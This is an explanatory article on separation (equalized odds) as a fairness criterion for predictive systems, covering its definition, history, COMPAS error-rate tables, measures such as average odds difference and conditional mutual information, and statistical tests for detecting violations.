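# Separation as a group fairness criterion, and the statistical tests for detecting its violation

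## What does separation require of a prediction?

Separation is a group fairness criterion for systems that make predictions about people, such as those lenders use to predict who will repay a loan, courts to predict which defendants will be arrested again, and clinics to predict who has a disease. It requires that, among people with the same actual outcome, predictions do not depend on group membership. The groups are usually defined by race or sex. A lender's system, for example, would have to approve the same share of good payers in every group, and also the same share of bad payers. To check for separation, an auditor compares the system's predictions with actual outcomes in each group.

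Three variables are enough to state this exactly. The true label Y is the outcome that the system tries to predict, as the test data record it. The sensitive attribute A is the characteristic that sorts people into groups. The prediction Ŷ is whatever the system outputs: a class, a score or a number. Separation means that Ŷ is independent of A given Y, in symbols Ŷ ⟂ A | Y. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, write it out as an equation that must hold for every group a, every label y and every prediction ŷ:

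P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y)

Separation requires that a member of group a with true label y receive the prediction ŷ with the same probability as everyone with label y, across all groups. It therefore compares groups only within a stratum, the set of people who share a label. Because conditional independence is symmetric, separation also means that once the true label is known, the prediction gives no information about a person's group. Conditional mutual information measures how much information remains when separation fails, and *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) proves that it is zero exactly when separation holds.

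The name comes from the *Classification* chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023). They draw the three variables as a chain, with the label Y separating the prediction from the sensitive attribute.

Separation can hold even when groups receive very different predictions overall. Suppose a lender approves 80 percent of the people who would repay and 20 percent of those who would not, in every group. If 90 percent of one group and 50 percent of another would repay, the lender approves 74 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second. This satisfies separation because the difference in approval rates comes entirely from the difference in repayment rates.

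### Two labels and two predictions

When Y and Ŷ can each be only 0 or 1, the equation yields four conditions for each group, one for each pairing of label and prediction. Two of them are redundant. Inside a stratum the probabilities of predicting 1 and of predicting 0 add up to one, so groups that agree on the first agree on the second. What is left is that two quantities must be equal in all groups:

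P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1), the true positive rate

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 0), the false positive rate

Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced the criterion to machine learning as "equalized odds" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Their definition covers variables of any type, but later authors mostly reserve the name for the binary case. For example, *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) uses "separation" for both scores and classes, and "equalized odds" only for binary classes.

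Hardt and colleagues also proposed a one-sided relaxation, equal opportunity, which equalizes the true positive rate across groups but doesn't constrain the false positive rate. They intended it for cases where Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as repaying a loan. People who would repay then have the same chance of getting a loan in every group, but the chance for people who would default may differ between groups. Barocas and colleagues point out that in risk prediction the bad outcome usually gets the label 1, which swaps the meaning of false positives and false negatives. If Y = 1 stands for a new arrest, the people wrongly denied a good outcome are the false positives, so a relaxation in the spirit of equal opportunity would equalize the false positive rate.

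### Several classes, scores and numbers

With more than two classes, separation is naturally stated in terms of the confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true label and one column for each prediction. Separation holds when each row, expressed as percentages of its total, is the same for all groups. The K percentages in a row sum to 100, so only K − 1 of them are free, and separation across m groups requires K(K − 1)(m − 1) equalities. A binary system with two groups requires two equalities, while a hospital triage system with four levels of urgency and five groups of patients requires 48.

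Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that equal opportunity does not carry over directly to predictions with more than two classes. With two classes, there is only one way to be wrong about each true class, so the share of correct answers also determines the share of that mistake. Suppose a triage system with three classes recognizes 80 percent of urgent patients in both of two groups, but sends the remaining 20 percent to "soon" in one group and to "routine" in the other. The rates of correct answers match, but separation fails, and the second group bears all the worse mistakes. An analyst who reduces the problem to "urgent" against "everything else" will see identical true positive rates, because the reduction merges the two kinds of mistake. Grazioso and colleagues call equality of the correct answers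 alone "diagonal equality". Equal rates of each separate kind of mistake are enough for full separation, because they also make the rates of correct answers equal for each true class.

Many systems output a score, which someone then turns into a decision with a cut-off. If the score satisfies separation, so does every decision that applies one common cut-off to it, because the decision depends only on the score. A decision can satisfy separation even when the score does not, since two groups can have equal error rates at a cut-off of 5 and unequal ones at 7. The score satisfies separation only if the rates agree at every possible cut-off. Analysts often plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves, which gives an ROC curve for each group. Barocas and colleagues warn that matching curves do not prove separation, because the groups may reach the same point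 at different cut-offs, and a common cut-off would then give them different error rates.

When the prediction is a number, such as an exam mark or an income, its entire distribution must match across groups within each stratum. Equal averages are not enough. If predictions for pupils whose true mark is 60 average 60 for both boys and girls but scatter twice as widely for girls, they violate separation. The sensitive attribute can also be a number, and Tang and Zhang mention the share of an ethnic group in a district's population.

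Separation can be unattainable for numerical predictions, however much data the developer has. In a simple setting where all relations are linear and at most one of two noise terms is normally distributed, no linear formula that uses the other available feature satisfies the criterion. Adding randomness to the predictions makes separation attainable under mild assumptions, but few people would want a loan decision to depend partly on a random draw.

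### Forerunners and reasons

The idea is much older than machine learning. After the United States outlawed discrimination in employment and in federally funded education with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers in educational and employment testing tried to define mathematically what makes a test fair, a history that Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, reconstruct. In 1971 Richard Darlington stated several candidates in terms of correlations. With ρ for correlation and Ŷ for the test score, the third of his criteria reads

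ρ(A, Ŷ) = ρ(A, Y) × ρ(Ŷ, Y)

The formula reflects the idea that group membership may influence the score only through the ability the test is meant to predict. If group and ability correlate at 0.2, and score and ability at 0.5, then group and score may correlate at no more than 0.1. With a perfect test, that limit would rise to 0.2. The formula is equivalent to a zero partial correlation between A and Ŷ given Y, and it coincides with separation only if the three variables are jointly normal.

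Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and in 1976 Petersen and Novick described equal true positive and true negative rates, the criterion now called equalized odds. They did not recommend it, partly because, they argued, it requires the outcome to be equally common in all groups. Hutchinson and Mitchell identify that claim as a mistake. Research on such criteria largely stopped soon afterwards, but test designers have used a related check since 1979. They check each question for separation by looking at whether people of equal ability answer it correctly at different rates depending on their group.

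Hardt and colleagues gave two main reasons for the criterion. First, a perfect predictor always satisfies it, because if Ŷ = Y, everyone in a stratum receives the same prediction regardless of A. Second, separation lets Ŷ depend on A only through Y. A lender may approve fewer people in a group with fewer good payers, but it may not use the group as a stand-in for the ability to pay. Hardt and colleagues also argued that because a model that works well only for the majority fails the criterion, developers have an incentive to collect better data on everybody else.

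None of this makes separation a certificate of quality. A system that approves every applicant, or approves by coin toss, satisfies it perfectly.

The two usual alternatives to separation are independence and sufficiency. Independence requires that Ŷ be independent of A, so that every group receives each prediction equally often, regardless of its true labels. Sufficiency requires that Y be independent of A given Ŷ, so that a given prediction is equally reliable for all groups. When the outcome is more common in one group than in another, a system that satisfies separation violates both alternatives, except in special cases.

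Separation depends only on the joint distribution of Ŷ, A and Y, so an auditor can test for it without access to the model or its inputs. With two groups and binary labels and predictions, the auditor needs only eight counts, one for each combination of Ŷ, A and Y.

### The COMPAS tables

The best-known eight counts in this field concern COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared them with later arrest records. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The true label is 1 for a defendant with a new arrest within two years. "High" means a score of 5 or more, which includes the scores that the tool's maker, Northpointe, labels "medium".

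| Group | True label | Rated high | Rated low | Total | Share rated high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | No new arrest (Y = 0) | 805 | 990 | 1,795 | 44.8% |
| White defendants | No new arrest (Y = 0) | 349 | 1,139 | 1,488 | 23.5% |
| Black defendants | New arrest (Y = 1) | 1,369 | 532 | 1,901 | 72.0% |
| White defendants | New arrest (Y = 1) | 505 | 461 | 966 | 52.3% |

The last column shows the rates that separation compares. Among defendants with no new arrest, the share rated high is the false positive rate, which was 805 out of 1,795 for Black defendants and 349 out of 1,488 for white defendants, a gap of 21.4 percentage points. Among defendants with a new arrest, this share is the true positive rate, and the gap is 19.7 points. Black defendants were more likely to be rated high whether or not they had a new arrest.

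Comparing overall accuracy would not have revealed most of this disparity. COMPAS was right about 63.8 percent of the Black defendants and 67.0 percent of the white ones, a difference of about three points. It gave too many high ratings to Black defendants and too many low ratings to white defendants, but an accuracy figure counts both kinds of mistake together.

The dataset includes too many people with a new arrest because of how ProPublica built it. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects this, which lowers the two-year rate of new arrests from 45.1 to 36.2 percent but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates. This is expected, because each of those rates is computed within a stratum of Y. Extra people with Y = 1 make that stratum larger, but they change the share rated high within it only if they differ from the people already there.

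### From a sample to a population

Separation is a statement about probabilities in a population, meaning all the people on whom a system is or will be used, but an auditor has only a sample. The population rate is the true positive or false positive rate that the system would show over the whole population, and the sample rate is the same rate calculated from the sample. Hardt and colleagues assumed that the population rates were known. That assumption is too strong for an audit with a few hundred cases.

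In *Comparative Separation*, Xi, Capak and colleagues (2026) simulated a classifier whose true positive rate in one group was exactly 80 percent. They drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 people, each including about 275 people who belonged to that group and had the label 1. The sample rates averaged 79.99 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so a single audit could easily have reported 77 or 83 percent. The other group's rate also varies from sample to sample, so the two sample rates will almost always differ somewhat even when the population rates are identical. A statistical test has to distinguish these chance differences from differences between the population rates.

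The null hypothesis, the statement a test can reject, is that separation holds in the population. In the binary case, Xi and colleagues split it into two hypotheses, one that true positive rates are equal across groups and one that false positive rates are. They count separation as violated if they reject either one.

In a small example, an auditor examines eight defendants with no new arrest, four from each of two groups. The system rated four of the eight high, all from the same group. If the groups' false positive rates are equal, any set of four people is equally likely to receive the four high ratings. There are 70 such sets, and in two of them all four people come from one group. The probability of a result this lopsided is therefore 2/70, or 2.9 percent.

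This figure is the p-value, the probability of getting data at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed data if that hypothesis is true. A split of three to one would have had an unremarkable p-value of 49 percent. Because the calculation assumes equal rates, the p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and 2.9 percent is not the chance that this system satisfies separation. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found this misreading and similar errors to be widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

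Before looking at the data, the auditor fixes a significance level, usually 5 percent, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below it. In the example, the p-value is 2.9 percent, so the auditor reports a violation. Reporting a violation when there is none is a Type I error, and the significance level caps how often this happens in a single test. Missing a violation that exists is a Type II error. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a violation of a given size, which equals one minus the Type II error rate.

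A test can have low power even when the violation is very large. Suppose the population false positive rates are 80 percent in one group and 20 percent in the other. With four people from each group, the p-value falls below 5 percent only if one group has four false positives and the other has none. The chance of that split is 0.8^8, or about 17 percent, so an auditor with these eight cases would miss the violation about five times out of six.

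## How is the size of a violation measured?

A p-value depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the violation, so an auditor also has to report how far the system is from separation. A test will usually detect a gap of half a percentage point with a million cases spread evenly over labels and groups, but it will usually miss a gap of 60 percentage points with eight cases, as in the last example. To measure the size of a violation, the auditor can either compare error rates directly or compute the conditional mutual information (CMI), which is the average information that the prediction carries about the sensitive attribute once the true label is known.

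### Gaps between error rates

With two groups and binary labels and predictions, the simplest measure is the equal opportunity difference, the true positive rate of one group minus that of the other. For COMPAS, subtracting white defendants' rate from Black defendants' rate gives 19.7 percentage points. False positives do not enter into it, so a value of zero establishes equal opportunity but not separation. The average odds difference brings them in by taking the mean of two gaps:

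AOD = ½ [(TPR₁ − TPR₀) + (FPR₁ − FPR₀)]

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and the subscripts mark the group. For COMPAS the result is 20.6 points. The order of subtraction is a convention that varies between authors. Xi and colleagues subtract group 0's rates from group 1's, while Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, do the reverse, so readers need to know the order to interpret the sign.

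Because the two gaps keep their signs, they can cancel. One classifier that Xi and colleagues simulated has true positive rates of 84 percent in group 1 and 76 percent in group 0, and false positive rates of 36 and 44 percent. The first gap is +8 points and the second is −8, so the average odds difference is zero. Yet the classifier treats group 0 worse in both strata, missing a larger share of its actual positives and wrongly flagging a larger share of its actual negatives. It correctly classifies 65 percent of group 0, compared with 75 percent of group 1.

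This blind spot matters because a model that works less well for one group, perhaps for lack of data on that group, tends to produce gaps with opposite signs. The average odds difference does capture a tilt towards predicting 1 for one group, whatever the true label. COMPAS has such a tilt, so its gaps have the same sign and don't cancel. Yu and colleagues interpret the measure in this way, and conclude that equalized odds holds only if the average odds difference and the equal opportunity difference are both zero.

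According to the manual of AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit that IBM launched, an average odds difference of 0 "indicates equality of odds". IBM's product documentation page *Average odds difference metric* gives the same reading. The simulated classifier is a counterexample to both, since it has a value of 0 but violates equalized odds. In April 2024 a user complained in AIF360's *Issues*, the project's public list of reported problems, that the toolkit wrongly presents the measure as a relaxation of equalized odds.

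AIF360 also offers an "average odds error", which averages the absolute values of the gaps. It is 8 points for the simulated classifier. Fairlearn, another open-source toolkit, takes the larger of the two gaps. Each measure is zero only when both gaps are zero.

With more than two groups, Fairlearn subtracts the lowest rate from the highest, once for true positives and once for false positives, and reports the larger difference. Yu and colleagues extend the average odds difference to many groups, but they add each group's two rates before comparing groups, so opposite gaps in the two rates still cancel.

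The largest gap between groups depends only on the two most extreme groups, which makes it sensitive to noise. Suppose the population true positive rate is 80 percent in every group and the sample contains 50 people with label 1 from each group. The largest gap between sample rates will average about 6 points with two groups and about 17 points with nine, even though the system satisfies separation.

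All of these measures subtract one rate from another, and dividing the rates can give a different picture. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) examine how the two approaches relate in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*. If a system wrongly flags 1 percent of one group and 9 percent of another, the gap is 8 points, as in the simulated classifier, but people in the second group are nine times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Fairlearn has a ratio measure that divides the lowest group's rate by the highest, for both true and false positives, and reports the smaller result. It is 0.52 for COMPAS and 0.82 for the simulated classifier. Unlike gaps, ratios change when one counts the opposite outcome. In COMPAS, the true positive rates have a ratio of 0.73, but the rates of missed new arrests have a ratio of 0.59.

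### Conditional mutual information

The number of rates to compare grows quickly with the number of classes and groups. Xu worked with census data in which the label is one of 20 occupations and the sensitive attribute is one of nine racial groups. Separation then requires 3,040 equalities, and nobody will read a list of 3,040 gaps. CMI reduces them to one number:

I(Ŷ; A | Y) = Σ_y P(y) Σ_a P(a | y) · D( P(Ŷ | a, y) ‖ P(Ŷ | y) )

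The innermost term, D, is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the first distribution is that of the predictions for members of group a with label y, and the second is that of the predictions for everyone with label y. For two distributions P and Q,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(ŷ) ln [P(ŷ) / Q(ŷ)]

where the sum runs over all possible predictions. The logarithm is positive for a prediction that the group receives more often than the stratum as a whole, and negative for one that it receives less often. D averages these logarithms over the predictions that the group actually receives. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The weight P(a | y) is the group's share of the stratum, so the inner sum is the average divergence within one stratum. The weight P(y) is the stratum's share of the population, and the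 outer sum averages over strata.

CMI is zero exactly when separation holds, because a divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical. This follows from the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, which is an equality only at x = 1. Applied to each ratio Q/P, it gives

−D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P ln (Q/P) ≤ Σ P (Q/P − 1) ≤ 0

Divergences are non-negative, so they cannot cancel out as signed gaps can. Their weighted average is zero only if every divergence with a positive weight is zero. Every group then has the same distribution of predictions as its stratum, which is the definition of separation.

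In the simulated classifier's stratum Y = 1, the system predicts 1 for 84 percent of group 1, 76 percent of group 0 and 80.4 percent of everyone. The divergence for group 1 is

0.84 ln (0.84/0.804) + 0.16 ln (0.16/0.196) = 0.0043 nats

and for group 0 it is 0.0058. Group 1 makes up 55 percent of this stratum, so the weighted average is 0.0050. The same calculation for Y = 0 gives 0.0033. Each label applies to half the population, and CMI is therefore about 0.0042 nats, although the average odds difference is zero.

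ProPublica's published COMPAS counts give a mutual information of 0.0254 nats among defendants with no new arrest and 0.0189 nats among those with one. The average, weighted by the sizes of the two strata, is a conditional mutual information (CMI) of 0.0224 nats. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* showed that the dataset contains too many new arrests, but using the corrected arrest rate of 36.2 percent raises CMI only to 0.023 nats because the values in the two strata are similar.

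| Measure | COMPAS (Black minus white) | Simulated classifier (group 1 minus group 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity difference | 19.7 points | 8.0 points |
| False positive rate difference | 21.4 points | −8.0 points |
| Average odds difference | 20.6 points | 0 |
| Average of absolute gaps | 20.6 points | 8.0 points |
| Largest gap | 21.4 points | 8.0 points |
| CMI | 0.0224 nats | 0.0042 nats |

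When the true label is ignored, the COMPAS ratings carry 0.0280 nats of information about race. Holding the label fixed only lowers this to 0.0224 nats, so the higher number of new arrests among Black defendants does not account for most of the dependence. In *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, Hertweck and Räz (2021) express CMI as the information that the prediction carries about the group overall, minus the information it carries about the label, plus the information it carries about the label within groups.

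When there are more than two classes, CMI also detects differences that true positive rates miss. In the earlier triage example, the system misclassified 20 percent of urgent patients in both groups, but the wrong classes differed between the groups. If the groups are equally large, the stratum of urgent patients adds 0.2 × ln 2, or 0.139 nats, times the stratum's share of all patients to the CMI.

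### Turning information into rate gaps

Few people have a feel for nats. For binary predictions and two groups, a short calculation turns them into percentage points. Within one stratum, let w₀ and w₁ be the groups' shares, r₀ and r₁ their rates of positive predictions, Δ = r₁ − r₀ the gap, and p = w₀r₀ + w₁r₁ the rate for the whole stratum. The distances from the common rate are then

r₁ − p = w₀Δ and r₀ − p = −w₁Δ

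Consider the divergence between a rate r and the common rate p as r moves away from p. At r = p both the divergence and its slope are zero, and its second derivative is 1/p + 1/(1 − p), which equals 1/(p(1 − p)). For small distances, therefore,

D ≈ (r − p)² / (2p(1 − p))

Inserting the two distances and weighting by the group shares gives the information in the stratum:

(w₁w₀²Δ² + w₀w₁²Δ²) / (2p(1 − p)) = w₀w₁Δ² / (2p(1 − p))

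The last step uses w₀ + w₁ = 1. If the groups are equally large and half of the predictions are positive, the expression simplifies to Δ²/2. A gap of 10 percentage points then corresponds to 0.005 nats, and a gap of 20 percentage points to 0.02 nats.

The approximation works well even for the large gaps in COMPAS. Among defendants with no new arrest, it gives 0.0249 nats, compared with the exact value of 0.0254. Solving the approximation for Δ using the exact value gives a gap of 21.6 percentage points, compared with the true gap of 21.4. The approximation becomes unreliable when either rate is close to 0 or 1.

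CMI grows roughly with the square of the gap, so halving every gap cuts it to about a quarter. A developer who reports having reduced CMI by 75 percent has roughly halved the difference that people experience. CMI also depends on the overall rate of positive predictions. It behaves a little like a ratio, in that the same gap counts for more when that rate is low. When only 10 percent of predictions are positive, a gap of 10 points between two equal-sized groups (5 against 15 percent) is worth about 0.014 nats, nearly three times as much as the same gap around 50 percent.

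### What a small value guarantees

Someone worried about a system may care about only some pairings of class and group. A journalist, for example, might ask whether it steers women towards poorly paid occupations. This can be tested by giving each predicted occupation a number and checking whether that number varies with sex. Xu proved that a small CMI limits what any such check can find.

Let h be any function that assigns a number to each prediction, and g any function that assigns a number to each group, both with bounded values. Within a stratum, their covariance measures how strongly the two numbers move together. According to the theorem, the absolute covariance, averaged over the strata, is at most

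max|h| · max|g| · √(2 · CMI)

The proof has four steps. First, the covariance in a stratum is the sum of h times g, weighted by the difference between the actual joint probability of each prediction and group and its value under separation. Second, that sum is at most max|h| · max|g| times the total of the absolute differences. Third, by Pinsker's inequality, this total is at most the square root of twice the information in the stratum. Fourth, because the square root is concave, the average of the roots over the strata is at most the root of the average.

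Xu states the theorem for functions that average zero within every stratum. With a binary prediction that is useful at all, only h = 0 meets this condition. But the proof also works without it, and the bound holds for every pair of bounded functions if one measures covariance from each stratum's own averages.

For COMPAS the bound is √(2 × 0.0224), or 0.212. If we score high ratings as +1 and low ratings as −1, and Black defendants as +1 and white defendants as −1, the average covariance is 0.195, which is close to the bound.

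With this scoring, however, the covariance equals 4w₀w₁Δ rather than the rate gap Δ. For two equally large groups, the factor 4w₀w₁ is 1, so the theorem limits the average gap itself. For a group that makes up 5 percent of each stratum, the factor is 0.19. A CMI of 0.005 nats therefore limits the average gap to 10 percentage points in the first case and 53 in the second, which is a very weak bound.

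Xu uses an extreme example to explain why the theorem uses maximum values where an ordinary correlation would use standard deviations. Suppose a group makes up one person in a thousand, and the prediction identifies its members perfectly. The correlation between prediction and group is 1, but their mutual information is only 0.0079 nats and the bound is only 0.126. Xu's example has no true label, but the same can happen inside a stratum, so a system can identify every member of a very small group and still have a low CMI.

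### Weaknesses of the measure

That sensitivity to group shares is probably the most serious weakness of CMI for audits, because the people fairness criteria are meant to protect often belong to small groups. Suppose that in every stratum a system predicts 1 for 60 percent of a minority and 40 percent of the majority. CMI is 0.020 nats if the groups are equally large but only 0.0016 nats if the minority is 2 percent of the population, although each member of the minority faces the same disadvantage in both cases. For the same reason, a system with identical error rates in two cities will have different CMI values if the cities differ in ethnic make-up.

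Label shares have a similar effect. Suppose a screening test for a disease that 1 percent of people have detects it in 90 percent of sick men but only 50 percent of sick women. With equal numbers of men and women, this 40-point gap adds only 0.001 nats to CMI, less than a 5-point gap across the whole population would add. An auditor can reveal such gaps by reporting the information in each stratum before averaging.

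CMI also shows only that the prediction carries information about the group, not which group is worse off. If the labels "Black" and "white" were swapped throughout the COMPAS data, CMI would still be 0.0224. Identifying the worse-off group requires comparing the two groups' rates.

Finally, a measure in nats has no natural threshold. Gap measures have conventional ones, though arbitrary. Holistic AI, a fairness toolkit, lists a range of ±0.1 for differences in true and false positive rates and for the average odds difference. COMPAS falls outside this range and the simulated classifier inside it. An auditor could convert a 10-point limit into nats, but the result depends on the group sizes and the share of positive predictions. For two groups of equal size, it is 0.005 if half of the predictions are positive and about 0.014 if a tenth are. It makes more sense to set a tolerance in rates,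 which people can debate, and convert it to nats for the population being audited.

### Measures on a scale from 0 to 1

Because CMI lacks a scale, researchers have normalized it. Hertweck and Räz divide it by H(A | Y), the uncertainty about a person's group that remains after the label is known. They credit this step to Steinberg and colleagues. The result is 0 under separation and 1 if the prediction and the label together always determine the group. For COMPAS, H(A | Y) is 0.666 nats, so the normalized value is 3.4 percent. The normalized value for the simulated classifier is 0.6 percent.

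Such percentages are easy to misread. A reader who learns that COMPAS violates separation "by 3.4 percent" probably won't realize that, among defendants with no new arrest, it rates 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as high risk. Hertweck and Räz themselves say that the philosophical meaning of values between 0 and 1 is an open question. Normalizing does help when comparing datasets, because it partly offsets differences in group shares.

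Another measure is maximal correlation, also called Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi correlation, which *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (Sohn, Lin and Song, 2026) defines as the highest correlation that any two functions, one of each variable, can reach. It is 0 only if the variables are independent, and 1 if one is a function of the other. The definition does not condition on the label, so for separation one has to apply it within each stratum. When prediction and group are both binary, it is the absolute value of their ordinary correlation, which for COMPAS is 0.22 among defendants with no new arrest and 0.20 among the others. Half its square is the small-gap approximation from above, so in the binary case the two measures contain nearly the same information. They differ for very small groups, as in Xu's example, where maximal correlation is 1. This makes maximal correlation better at detecting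 when a system singles out a few people, but also prone to false alarms when a sample contains only a few members of a group.

The kernel partial correlation coefficient uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two predictions are. The true label leaves some of the variation in predictions unexplained, and the coefficient is the share of this remaining variation that group membership explains. It is 0 under separation, provided the kernel is rich enough, and 1 if label and group together determine the prediction. For binary predictions it reduces to a ratio of variances, which is about 4 percent for COMPAS. Its main advantage is that the same definition works for numbers, texts or images, where there are no cells to count.

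### Estimating CMI from counts

The formulas so far assume known probabilities. The plug-in estimate replaces these with observed frequencies, as the COMPAS calculation did. It is simple but too high on average, because chance differences between the groups' sample rates add a positive amount whichever group they favour.

The small-gap approximation shows by how much. Take a stratum of n_y people in which two groups have the same population rate p. The sample gap is zero on average, but its expected square is its variance:

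p(1 − p) / (n_y w₀) + p(1 − p) / (n_y w₁) = p(1 − p) / (n_y w₀w₁)

Put this in the place of Δ² in w₀w₁Δ² / (2p(1 − p)), and everything cancels except 1/(2n_y). The stratum enters CMI with weight n_y/n, where n is the size of the whole sample, so it contributes 1/(2n) whatever its size. Two strata contribute 1/n. In the general case, with K_Y labels, K_Ŷ predicted classes and K_A groups, Xu derives the leading term of the bias as

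K_Y (K_Ŷ − 1)(K_A − 1) / (2n)

For the 6,150 defendants in the COMPAS table, this bias is 0.00016 nats, which is negligible compared with the table's CMI of 0.0224. For a sample of 1,000 from the simulated classifier, it is 0.001, a quarter of the true CMI. With 200 cases, a binary system that satisfies separation will have an average estimated CMI of about 0.005, the same value that gaps of 10 percentage points would produce.

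The usual correction, named after Miller and Madow, subtracts this term from the estimate. The corrected estimate can be negative, although the true CMI cannot. A negative value means that the sample shows less dependence than chance alone would produce on average. The correction removes the average error, but estimates still vary between samples. In samples of 1,000 from the simulated classifier, their standard deviation would be roughly 0.003 nats, about three times the bias. The test built on the estimate is used to judge whether it is larger than chance can explain.

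With many classes, the correction itself becomes unreliable unless the sample is large. For 20 labels, 20 predicted classes and nine groups, the numerator is 20 × 19 × 8 = 3,040. At n = 576,000, about the size of the larger of Xu's two census datasets, the bias is 0.003 nats. At n = 2,500, about the size of the smaller one, the formula gives 0.61 nats. That figure is too unreliable to subtract, because the formula is a large-sample approximation that assumes every combination of label, prediction and group is possible and reasonably common. The 2,500 people are spread over 3,600 combinations, most of which must be empty. For a test set a fifth of that size, which is what Xu's fivefold cross-validation leaves, the formula gives about 3 nats, more than the maximum possible CMI with nine groups, which is ln 9, or about 2.2 nats.

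Yet Xu reports values as low as 0.001 nats on the smaller dataset. This is possible because Xu uses "soft" counts, which average the models' predicted probabilities for each occupation within each combination of label and group. A hard count would instead record one predicted occupation per person. Probabilities vary less from person to person than all-or-nothing predictions do, so chance differences between groups are smaller, which reduces the bias. Xu therefore treats the bias formula as a reference for hard counts only.

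### Scores and the decisions made from them

Soft and hard counts can also disagree regardless of sample size, because decisions can satisfy separation when the scores behind them do not. If everyone in a stratum scores 0.6 in one group and 0.9 in the other, the gap in decisions is zero with a cut-off of 0.5 and 100 percentage points with a cut-off of 0.7.

Xu found a milder form of this in an experiment with CelebA, a set of 202,599 face photographs. The models had to predict whether a person was smiling, and the sensitive attribute was sex. Xu trained them with several methods for reducing violations and measured each model twice, once on its predicted probabilities and once on the yes-or-no decisions made by applying a cut-off to them. Several methods produced what Xu calls a masking effect, in which the probabilities still clearly depended on sex but the decisions came close to satisfying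 separation.

In Xu's summary, seven methods kept the average of the two error-rate gaps within 5 points when judged by their decisions, but only three did when judged by their probabilities, and one of those three predicted no better than chance. The design of the experiment favoured the decisions, because Xu chose each cut-off on the training data to balance accuracy against these same gaps. But developers who must meet a fairness target are likely to choose cut-offs the same way, and an audit of their decisions then holds only for the cut-off they chose.

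Soft counts can also miss violations, because for binary labels they compare only the groups' average probabilities within each stratum. If everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0.3 and half 0.7, the averages agree and the soft-count CMI is zero, but a cut-off of 0.6 produces a gap of 50 percentage points between the groups' positive prediction rates. Applying a cut-off and averaging probabilities both discard part of the score, and neither result can contain more information about the group than the score itself. An auditor who finds no dependence in either has therefore not shown that the score satisfies separation. Showing that requires estimating the CMI of the full score with an estimator designed for continuous data.

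## How is separation tested when labels and predictions are categories?

Separation is fairly easy to test when labels are categorical. If a label has only a few values, many people share each value, so an auditor can make one table per value, with a row for each group and a column for each prediction, test each table for ordinary independence, and combine the results. Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, describe this method for a conditioning variable (here, the label) with two values, and show that it can't be used when that variable is continuous.

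### Two z-tests

With two groups and binary labels and predictions there are two tables, and testing them means comparing two pairs of rates. For the true positive rates, Xi and colleagues use the statistic

z = (TPR₁ − TPR₀) / √( TPR₁(1 − TPR₁)/n₁ + TPR₀(1 − TPR₀)/n₀ )

The rates are sample rates, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people with label 1 in each group. The denominator is the standard error of the gap, which measures how far the sample gap typically lies from the population gap. If the population rates are equal and the sample is large, z approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It falls outside ±1.96 in about 5 percent of samples, so an auditor testing at the 5 percent level rejects equality when |z| exceeds 1.96. The test for false positive rates applies the same formula to people with label 0.

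In the COMPAS data, the true positive rates differ by 0.197 with a standard error of 0.019, so z is 10.3. The false positive rates differ by 0.214 with a standard error of 0.016, so z is 13.3. Both p-values are below 10⁻²⁴.

These calculations assume a fixed model and independent test data that played no part in building it. A model usually makes fewer mistakes on its training data than on new people, so its error rates on that data are a poor guide to its error rates in the population. The calculations also assume that each person appears only once. If the same defendant appears five times, the formula counts one piece of evidence as five, and the standard error comes out too small.

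### Two chances of a false alarm

Xi and colleagues count separation as violated if either z-test rejects. This gives a system that satisfies separation two chances to fail. Each test has a 95 percent chance of correctly not rejecting, and because the two tests use different people, their results are independent. The chance that neither rejects is 0.95², or 0.9025, so the Type I error rate of the whole procedure is

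1 − 0.95² = 0.0975

This is almost twice the 5 percent a reader would expect. Xi and colleagues confirmed it by simulating a classifier with exactly equal error rates. In 10,000 samples of 1,000 people each, the procedure reported a violation 9.60 percent of the time. The rate was 9.61 percent with 2,000 people per sample, so collecting more data does not fix the problem.

The higher false alarm rate changes how to read their experiments on real data. They repeatedly split German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, in half, trained a logistic regression model on one half and tested it on the other. In 1,000 runs, the tests found a violation by sex 52.3 percent of the time. After Reweighing, a method that weights the training cases so that both groups have the same mix of labels, the tests found one 13.5 percent of the time. That is not far from the 9.75 percent expected for a system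 with no violation, though it would look like a clear remaining violation if the expected rate were 5 percent.

The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the two z-tests then uses a level of 2.5 percent and rejects when |z| exceeds 2.24. The correction works whether or not the tests are independent, because the chance that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. For independent tests it is slightly too strict, with a total error rate of 1 − 0.975², or 4.94 percent.

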